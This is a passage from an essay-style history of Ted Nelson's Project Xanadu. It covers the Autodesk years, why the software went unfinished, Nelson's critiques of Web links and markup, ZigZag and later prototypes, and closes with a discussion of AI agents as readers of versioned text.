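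Nelson (2000) later described the aim as "frictionless, non-negotiated quotation at any time and in any amount". Nobody would have to ask a publisher for permission, and the automatic payment would make up for the lost right to refuse. Dividing the money by length is crude, since a single quoted line may be the only reason to read an essay. The scheme also depended on users' honesty. Wolf says the system forbade literal copying, but anyone could retype a speech, and the computer would then credit the typist.

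### Who decides what the reader sees

Nelson thought the design also had a political purpose. A reader can close a printed book or skip to the end, but in *Literary Machines* he warned that teaching software could trap its users, giving them only the choices its planner intended, with "no overview and no way to step out of it". According to Stevens, he added that artificial intelligence systems could also be deciding what readers see. This worry fits well with his scepticism in 1974, because a simple rule for choosing the next screen can confine a reader just as well as a machine that thinks. On a page appealing for recruits, he wrote that the Xanadu group hoped to save humanity by spreading intelligence, "Not artificial, but the human kind".

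Xanadu would have let anyone publish a rival version of a text or attach a criticism, and readers could have followed a link to either. This would have stopped a publisher from sealing off a text, but it would have helped less with a famous passage. If ten thousand documents linked to Hamlet's soliloquy, a program would have to decide which to show first, and whoever wrote it would have much of the power that worried Nelson. He expected a collection on that scale, forecasting that within forty years hundreds of millions of people at a time would be reading from billions of documents. He conceded, though, that his own system "may or may not work technically on such a scale".

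### Datapoint and the sale to Autodesk

Nelson edited the magazine *Creative Computing* in 1980 and 1981, then joined Datapoint, a computer company in San Antonio, Texas, where Miller and Greene also worked. He designed a text system for offices, but Datapoint dropped it in 1982. Nelson believes the company failed because it gave up technical development, while Wolf says it collapsed in a financial scandal.

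Gregory meanwhile kept the Xanadu code going, largely at his own expense. In 1983 he and Nelson founded the Xanadu Operating Company, or XOC, to continue the work. XOC held the rights to sell the software to industry, and Nelson kept the rights to use it for publishing. For several years Gregory showed the unfinished system to investors, who lost interest. Then, at a hackers' conference in 1987, he met John Walker, the founder of Autodesk, whose technical drawing software had brought in more than $54 million that year. Walker could see that the code was incomplete, but he thought it had never had a serious commercial effort behind it.

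On 6 April 1988 Walker announced that Autodesk would acquire 80 per cent of Xanadu. "By 1989, it will be a product," he said, "and by 1995, it will begin to change the world." The programmers got salaries, an office in Palo Alto and nearly a million dollars a year. A contract known as the Silver Agreement gave Nelson the exclusive right to build a publishing business that paid royalties, using whatever software the programmers completed. Autodesk also made him a Distinguished Fellow and gave him an office at its headquarters in Sausalito, more than an hour's drive from the programmers.

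The contract barred Nelson from taking part in the design. He describes his job as publicising Xanadu around the world, and in 1990 he gave six keynote speeches from Las Vegas to Tokyo. He also came to the programmers' Tuesday meetings and lectured them energetically, but he had no power to enforce his opinions. Visitors could easily misjudge his role. In April 1991, the *Programming Paradigms* column in Dr. Dobb's Journal said that Nelson had "reassembled virtually his entire original Xanadu team". Nelson did explain to the columnist that Autodesk was building only a server, the program that stores and delivers documents, and not the worldwide library.

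### From xu88 to xu92

Gregory had promised Walker a finished product in 18 months. In the first months he got the existing server far enough along to send a test version to some users, who found that it did not work. Gregory thought he could fix it, but Miller thought the problems were more fundamental. In his view, the program handled transclusion clumsily, ran slowly and would not be able to handle a large collection. It also could not keep track of different versions of a document, one of Nelson's basic requirements since 1965.

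Miller and colleagues who had come from Xerox PARC, a research laboratory, won the argument, and the team threw out the old code. The replacement, xu92, used a new structure called the ent, which the engineer Eric Drexler had designed after studying enfilades. The programmers tried out their ideas in Smalltalk, a language suited to quick experiments, and planned to translate the results into C++ for the finished product. But the ideas kept changing, and Michael McClary, who worked on the translation, often found that the architects had redesigned a part before he could start on it. When Jonathan Shapiro arrived to write the documentation and asked who the typical customer would be, he got vague answers.

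In February 1992 Autodesk reported a bad quarter and its share price collapsed. Carol Bartz took over as chief executive that spring, and on 20 August the company announced that it was giving up Xanadu. In the press release, included in Autodesk's *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992), Bartz said that Xanadu had an exciting future but did not fit the "core business". This may have been a polite reference to the project being more than two years late. But releasing a product might not have saved Xanadu, since on the same day Autodesk also dropped AMIX, an online market for information that had recently opened to the public.

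The Silver Agreement then hindered a rescue. Shapiro, now in charge of XOC, hoped to sell the technology to Kinko's, a chain of copy shops that needed to track royalties on course materials. That was very close to the business the agreement reserved for Nelson. Nelson wanted control of the company, the programmers refused to work under him, and by the time they had settled the dispute, Kinko's senior managers had stopped returning calls.

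ewen, in *Ted Nelson Releases Xanadu 77*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, announced the release of the Xanadu source code in August 1999. It was not much use to other programmers. Gwern, in *Project Xanadu*, a retrospective essay, quotes the programmer Don Hopkins, who complained that a compiler had generated the C++ from Smalltalk and that the result was "unreadable and practically useless". The older design did better. In 2004 Gregory announced that xu88 was working at last, and another programmer, Jeff Rush, converted it from C to Python.

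### Why the software was not finished

Nelson blames the redesign, calling the decision to discard xu88 a "catastrophic misdecision" by people who had an almost finished system. Gregory agreed, and told Wolf that he had been within six months of shipping. The 2004 announcement partly supports them, because it suggests that xu88 was not a dead end, but it is weaker evidence about the schedule. Getting the program to work took 16 years, and although a full-time team would surely have been quicker, nobody knows by how much. Miller also said that xu92 was six months from completion when the funding stopped, and the programmers had given Nelson the same estimate whenever he asked.

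The redesign also cannot explain the years before 1988, when xu92 did not exist and the group still released nothing. Lack of money accounts for much of that delay. Walker's explanation covers both periods. In remarks that Wolf quotes, he wrote that the team believed it could design, all at once, a system for "quadrillions of individuals over billions of years". He thought this approach was "as bogus as astrology", because nobody can foresee the problems that ruin a project. Walker had an interest in saying so, since he had bought the project and promised the public a date. But his description fits what happened. The group spent most of the summer of 1979 and much of its time at Autodesk on design, and in both periods it had no customers to tell it which parts mattered.

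The tools made things worse. At a 2024 party for the fiftieth anniversary of *Computer Lib*, Gwern heard a former Xanadu programmer recall that converting the Smalltalk to C++ and compiling it took about a week. This is a second-hand report of a memory more than thirty years old, but if it is roughly right, the team could have tested the complete C++ program only about fifty times a year. Slow builds help explain why so little of the design became a usable product, but not why the programmers kept changing it, since they could still experiment in Smalltalk. The team was partly responsible for the slow builds because it had chosen to work in two languages.

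Rob Jellinghaus, who tried to write a user interface for the system after Autodesk withdrew, found that the links and version comparisons did work, "provided you were a rocket scientist". Fetching one piece of text took about twenty lines of difficult code, and it was slow. A customer would have discovered these problems within a day. Crawford (2022), in a commentary on Wolf's article, concludes that the team should have shipped continually, because shipping forces decisions about what to leave out. That seems the best explanation of the project's failure, and it makes Nelson's complaint part of a larger one. The team released nothing because Miller did not want to put out a "creaky and crippled" version after ten years of promises. Had Autodesk sold even a limited xu88 in 1989, the programmers could have improved it while people used it.

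### Wolf's article and the record

Wolf called Xanadu "the longest-running vaporware story in the history of the computer industry". Vaporware is software that its makers announce but do not deliver, and Xanadu fits that definition. Nelson had been promising an imminent release since around 1980, and nobody could buy Xanadu when Wolf's article appeared in June 1995. Stevens, who is much more sympathetic, says that a nearly working version existed in 1988 but never went through quality control or reached the market. The word "vaporware" is misleading if it suggests that there was no software, since Wolf himself reported a test server, a working demonstration and 300,000 lines of code. Wolf also counted thirty years from Nelson's first ideas, but a full team of programmers had been paid to work on Xanadu for only about four of them.

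Nelson's *Curriculum Vitae*, a record of his career, differs from Wolf's article in several places. It confirms that Nelson had no authority over the design at Autodesk, so Wolf's account of his unfinished personal projects does little to explain what went wrong there. It dates XOC to 1983, as Stevens does, whereas Wolf describes it as a new company that came out of the Autodesk deal. It also says that Tim Berners-Lee's original proposal for the World Wide Web cites Nelson, whereas Wolf wrote that Berners-Lee was "completely ignorant of the Xanadu propaganda". Citing Nelson does not prove that Berners-Lee had studied Xanadu, but it is hard to reconcile with Wolf's phrase.

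Wolf also made transclusion sound more impractical than it was. He wrote that it allowed "no redundancy", so every text could exist only as an original, to which everyone in the world would need instant access. But under a list of 17 rules for Xanadu, which Gwern reprints, servers would automatically keep extra copies of every document and move documents according to how often people in each place used them. *Hamlet* needed a single address, but any number of machines could hold the text. Wolf's claim that the programmers never solved the problem of speed is better supported. Jellinghaus had worked with the code and found it slow, and nobody ever ran Xanadu with enough documents and readers to test whether General Enfilade Theory was right.

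## Academic posts and criticism of the Web, 1993 to 2026

When Autodesk gave up Xanadu, the World Wide Web was already running. Nelson left the company in 1993 and wrote for *NewMedia* magazine. According to the CV he compiled in 2011, he then held research fellowships in Sapporo, Japan, from 1994 to 1996, the second at Hokkaido University, and taught at Keio University from 1996 to 2002. Keio gave him a doctorate in 2002 for a thesis called "Philosophy of Hypertext". He had also been a visiting professor at Southampton since 1997, and he spent part of 2003 at Nottingham before joining the Oxford Internet Institute in 2004. He says he stayed until 2009, though other accounts give an earlier date.

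In 1998 the international Web conference in Brisbane gave Nelson a lifetime achievement award, which was awkward because he thought the Web was a mistake. France made him an Officer of Arts and Letters in 2001.

Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the Web at the physics laboratory CERN, credited Nelson with the word "hypertext" in his 1989 proposal, although he dated the coinage to the 1950s. He also described Xanadu in his book *Weaving the Web* (1999), but did not say that he had taken the Web's design from it. Nelson's CV calls the Web "arguably" derivative of his work, but in *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever* (1999) he wrote that the Web "was what we were trying to *prevent*". In an interview that year, quoted in *The Magical Place of Literary Memory™*, he conceded that the Web "works differently, but has the same penetration" as he had expected of Xanadu.

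### Links that break

A Web link contains the address of a file on a particular machine. If the owner moves the file, the link fails, and if the owner rewrites it, the link may lead to something different. Nelson compared the link's target to a shop window, which people see "however it may be currently decorated, or boarded up". The linked page has no record of the link, so its readers cannot tell who has commented on it.

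Nelson's alternative was to attach the link to the characters themselves. In his example, Adam publishes a document of 300 characters, and Barker publishes a comment on characters 101 to 200. Adam then inserts 67 new characters. The link stays on the 100 characters Barker chose, wherever they have moved. In a third version, Adam deletes characters 101 to 166, and the link stays on the remaining 34.

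This keeps the link working, but the comment may no longer make sense. Suppose Barker was disputing Adam's claim that the ferry never ran late, and all that survives is 34 characters about the ferry being green. Barker's objection is now linked to a statement that nobody disputes. Nelson knew this could happen and left it to "the reader's intelligence, plus access to other versions".

Gwern thinks the problem is more basic, because authors rewrite their text so thoroughly that eventually none of the original characters may remain. The link is then useless unless somebody has kept every old version. Gwern's own site gives a passage a name and links to the name, so the wording can change. But only the owner of a page can name its passages, whereas Barker did not need Adam's help. Some newer Web links include a few words from the passage for the browser to find. These do not need the owner's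 help either, but they fail once the words change.

### Markup, paper and files

Nelson made a related complaint about markup, the codes that tell a computer which words are a heading or should appear in italics. HTML, the language of Web pages, puts these codes in the text itself. In "Embedded Markup Considered Harmful" (1997), Nelson called this "one of the worst mistakes of the current software world", a remark quoted in *Markup = BAD*, a slide by Simon St. Laurent, a writer on markup languages. Nelson admitted in the same essay that his objection was partly a "religious conflict".

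Nelson also had practical reasons, which he listed on another slide, *Why Ted Nelson Thinks Markup is WRONG*. Codes in the text disrupt any system that locates a passage by counting characters, and they cause trouble when somebody quotes a passage into a document with different formatting. They also have to nest inside one another, but the parts of real documents often overlap. In a poem, for example, a sentence may begin halfway through one line and end halfway through the next, so neither unit contains the other. St. Laurent did not see why the first point was a difficulty, since he edited such files by hand, but he thought overlap was the hardest of Nelson's criticisms to answer.

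Nelson proposed keeping the text in one file and the codes in another, which would refer to the text by position. One file of codes could then mark the lines of the poem and another its sentences. *Can we do this in XML?* shows that ordinary markup tools can manage a version of this. But an edit shifts the position of all the text after it, so the codes soon point to the wrong words unless the software corrects them. Xanadu's permanent addresses would have prevented that. Without them, embedded codes have the advantage of moving with the words they describe.

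Nelson also thought software imitated paper, and badly. In *Toward a Deep Electronic Literature* (2007), he wrote that Microsoft Word and Adobe Acrobat "simulate paper under glass", because a reader could not write in the margins. He was wrong about Acrobat. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *ted nelson & the ideologies of documents* (2005) had already noted that people could annotate Acrobat files, though they could not easily change the contents.

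His better objection was that these programs showed no connection between a passage in one window and the same passage in another. He wanted "transpointing windows", in which lines across the screen join the matching passages and follow them as the reader scrolls. In 1972 he had published a mock-up made of cardboard and celluloid. With these windows, a writer could pull passages from an old draft into a new one and see what was still unused. The ordinary clipboard hides whatever the writer has cut. *Starting Over* (2001), a listener's notes on one of Nelson's lectures, records that he showed the audience a Blaise Pascal manuscript that had been cut up and rearranged, and called the Macintosh version of cut and paste "hide and plug".

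Nelson blamed all this on the convention that one document must be one file. Since a link has to be stored inside a file, it can only point outward. The file also needs a name and a place in a hierarchy of folders, even when several would suit it. For example, a lawyer's 1931 letter about a ferry accident could go under "ferries", "1931" or "lawyers". This last complaint is the easiest to answer, because a user can put shortcuts to the letter in the other two folders, and Nelson himself accepted such shortcuts as a form of transclusion. However, these shortcuts can't point to a single paragraph inside the letter.

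### ZigZag

ZigZag, which Nelson dates to 1986, was his attempt to replace files and folders. It starts from the spreadsheet, in which each cell has neighbours above, below and on either side. Nelson dropped the rule that the cells must form a rectangle and let users add as many directions, or "dimensions", as they need. In any one dimension, a cell can have at most one neighbour before it and one after it.

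Suppose Ana belongs to a family and works for a ferry company.

| Dimension | Cells, in order |
|---|---|
| Family | Ruth, Ana, Leo |
| Employer | Harbour Ferries, Ana, Omar |

Ana is a single cell on both lists. A user reading down the family list can switch at Ana to the other list and find that she works with Omar at Harbour Ferries. If the user corrects the spelling of her name, the correction appears in both lists. A third dimension could order everyone by age without changing the first two.

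The one-neighbour rule causes the same kind of trouble as in the zippered lists of 1965. If Ana takes a second job at the bridge office, her cell cannot also join that office's list in the employer dimension. The user has to add a dimension for second jobs or make another cell for her.

Nelson's CV calls ZigZag's structure arguably the most general data structure, on the grounds that it can produce a regular array but an array cannot produce it. That seems wrong, because a plain table with three columns can record every connection, with "Ruth, family, Ana" as one row and "Harbour Ferries, employer, Ana" as another. ZigZag adds a way to move through the connections and see them from any cell. This suits a subject like genealogy, which Nelson used in his 2001 demonstration. He pointed out that his family tree was really a lattice, because the women in his family had ancestors too.

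Andrew Pam, a programmer in Australia, built a prototype of ZigZag in 1997, and others followed in Finland and England. Researchers tried the structure on chemistry, bioinformatics and archival storage. According to the Internet Archive's *ted nelson and zigzag* (2010), Nelson and several guest programmers spent a month at the Archive working on another version. These were mostly research projects and demonstrations. Nelson held that people had to use ZigZag to understand it, which can't have helped him persuade those who hadn't tried it.

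### Later pieces of Xanadu

Nelson and his colleagues also kept building parts of Xanadu. In 1998 he and Ian Heath produced a demonstration of transpointing windows. Its connecting lines followed the text as the windows moved, but users could not edit anything or save the connections. In 1999 Ka-Ping Yee wrote a viewer for the old xu88 server that could edit text, links and transclusions. A team at Keio, with a Japanese government grant, made connected quotations work in ordinary Web browsers, though Netscape and Explorer displayed them differently.

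At Oxford, Nelson simplified xu88 into a format called Transliterature, which used ordinary Web servers. He dropped the enfilades and the attempt to find every reuse of a passage anywhere in the world. Readers could still go from a quotation to its source, but could no longer count on finding everyone who had quoted a passage.

OpenXanadu, released in 2014, ran in a Web browser. It displayed a finished document made partly of passages from other texts, with those texts alongside, and readers could move from a quotation to its place in the original. They could not write new documents with it, so it showed what a page of Xanadu might look like but did not test what would happen when strangers linked to one another's work and charged for it.

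### Would readers want it?

Gwern saw a similar demonstration, based on the Book of Genesis, at the 2024 party for *Computer Lib*, and thought it "completely unreadable" because the connecting lines crossed the text and the small screen had no room for the commentaries. Gwern concluded that side-by-side quotation is "a solution in search of a problem". Hardly any text besides Genesis has attracted centuries of commentary on every line. Nelson laid out his own books by hand and could have printed quotations beside their sources, but Gwern found no examples in the two books at the party. Film editors can also show two shots at once, but they nearly always cut from one to the other.

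These are strong arguments against making parallel windows the normal way to read, but weaker ones against offering them as an option. One of Nelson's 1999 examples showed a draft of the Declaration of Independence beside the final text, with the shared passages joined. Anyone checking a revised contract or bill needs a similar view. Nelson noted that programmers already had tools for comparing versions, though he found them hard to use. Gwern eventually added line-by-line commentary to the site around 2023, for an analysis of a short story.

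The site has also adopted more of Nelson's ideas than the criticism suggests. Each page lists the pages that link to it and shows the passage around each link. The site uses transclusion for the summaries that pop up when a reader points at a link, and sections expand in place from a title to an abstract to the full text. This "zooming", which Gwern presents as an alternative to Xanadu, closely resembles the stretchtext that Nelson described at Harcourt in 1966. Gwern does reject the parallel layout and the linking of exact ranges of characters.

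Gwern controls the site, so the success of two-way links there does not show whether they would work among strangers. On the open Web, spammers abused trackbacks, which notified a blog when another blog linked to it. Xanadu would have let them attach an advertisement to any famous passage. In 1999 Nelson planned for readers to filter the links by author or collection and to follow other people's recommendations. That would hide most of the spam, but it could also hide good objections by people the reader had never heard of.

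Gwern also expects copyright holders to refuse the royalty scheme "with horror and loathing". By 1999 Nelson had made the scheme voluntary and was calling it "transcopyright". A holder who joins gives permission in advance for all quotation and supplies the quoted words from a server, which may charge a small fee. Nelson suggested that readers set a limit, such as one cent, below which their software would pay automatically.

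If most publishers refused, the scheme would still be lawful and workable, but it might contain little worth quoting. Nelson cited a 1998 ACM copyright policy as an endorsement in principle. The policy allowed people to copy links to the society's papers but, as he admitted, did not mention his main point, the right to republish passages. The voluntary scheme also brings back the problem of broken links in a worse form. When a Web link fails, the essay that contains it is still complete, but if a publisher's server shuts down and nobody else holds the text, every essay that transcludes it is missing that passage. Nelson expected other servers to keep copies, but the publisher would first have to permit this.

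Stevens focuses more on what the Web lost by omitting such connections. He argues that Nelson's insistence on traceable text was an early warning about misinformation. He also thinks the Web's looseness let companies such as Google and Facebook build much more rigid systems on top of it, which steer people towards advertising. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, argued similarly in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that two-way links would have preserved the context of information and made it possible to pay the people it came from.

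The argument about context is right, because a reader who can open the speech behind a quotation can see whether someone has trimmed it unfairly. But a false statement can have a clear origin, and anyone who wants to conceal a source can paraphrase it. The argument about corporate power is more doubtful. Xanadu would have needed a program to rank its links, and whoever owned that program could have sold advertising too. The Xanadu software would have belonged at first to Autodesk. Berners-Lee's design won partly because anyone could set up a server without buying a licence.

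### Agents as readers

In *The Future of Information* (1997), Nelson mocked the future he thought electronic media pundits imagined. In a passage that Müller-Prove transcribes, people flutter through a storm of information, "ignorant like butterflies", while "Agents, or leprechauns" guide them to one pretty picture or fact after another. They can ask questions in English, and "little men and bunny rabbits" talk to them from the screen to make them feel better about a world they understand "less and less".

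He was writing about the software agents that people were forecasting in the 1990s, not today's AI models. The passage continues his 1974 argument for showing readers the texts rather than having a machine digest them. Asking a computer questions in English may leave people understanding less, but that depends a good deal on how they use the answers, since someone can ask for an explanation to prepare for reading the source.

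Nathan Sobo's *Xanadu Was Waiting for Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents are the ideal readers of Xanadu. Sobo works at Zed, a company that makes software for programmers, and the article promotes the company's new product, Delta. He argues that the Web's simple links were good enough because people never wanted to follow every link or compare every version, and that agents, which carry out long tasks such as repairing a program, will patiently read all of it.

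Delta keeps the changes that programmers and agents make between saved versions of a program, and the conversations in which they decided on those changes. Each fragment of code has a permanent identity, so a reference to it still works after the surrounding lines move, much as Barker's link did. An agent can look up why somebody wrote a line and cite the discussion, and a person can check the citation.

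Programming is a sensible place to try this, because changing one character can matter and teams already keep old versions. In 1999 Nelson suggested that large software projects should let people see how code moves. But Sobo is selling a product, and an agent that can read the whole history may not do better work than one that reads only the current code and a short summary. A fair test would compare the same agents on the same repairs, with and without the history.

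Sobo is less reliable on Nelson himself. He writes that Xanadu would not work with lesser formats, but the Keio team had put its quotations into ordinary Web pages by 1999. He also says that Nelson "didn't imagine artificial readers", but Nelson had imagined them by 1997 and objected that people would stop reading for themselves. An agent that cites the exact passage it relied on would partly meet that objection if somebody opens the passage.
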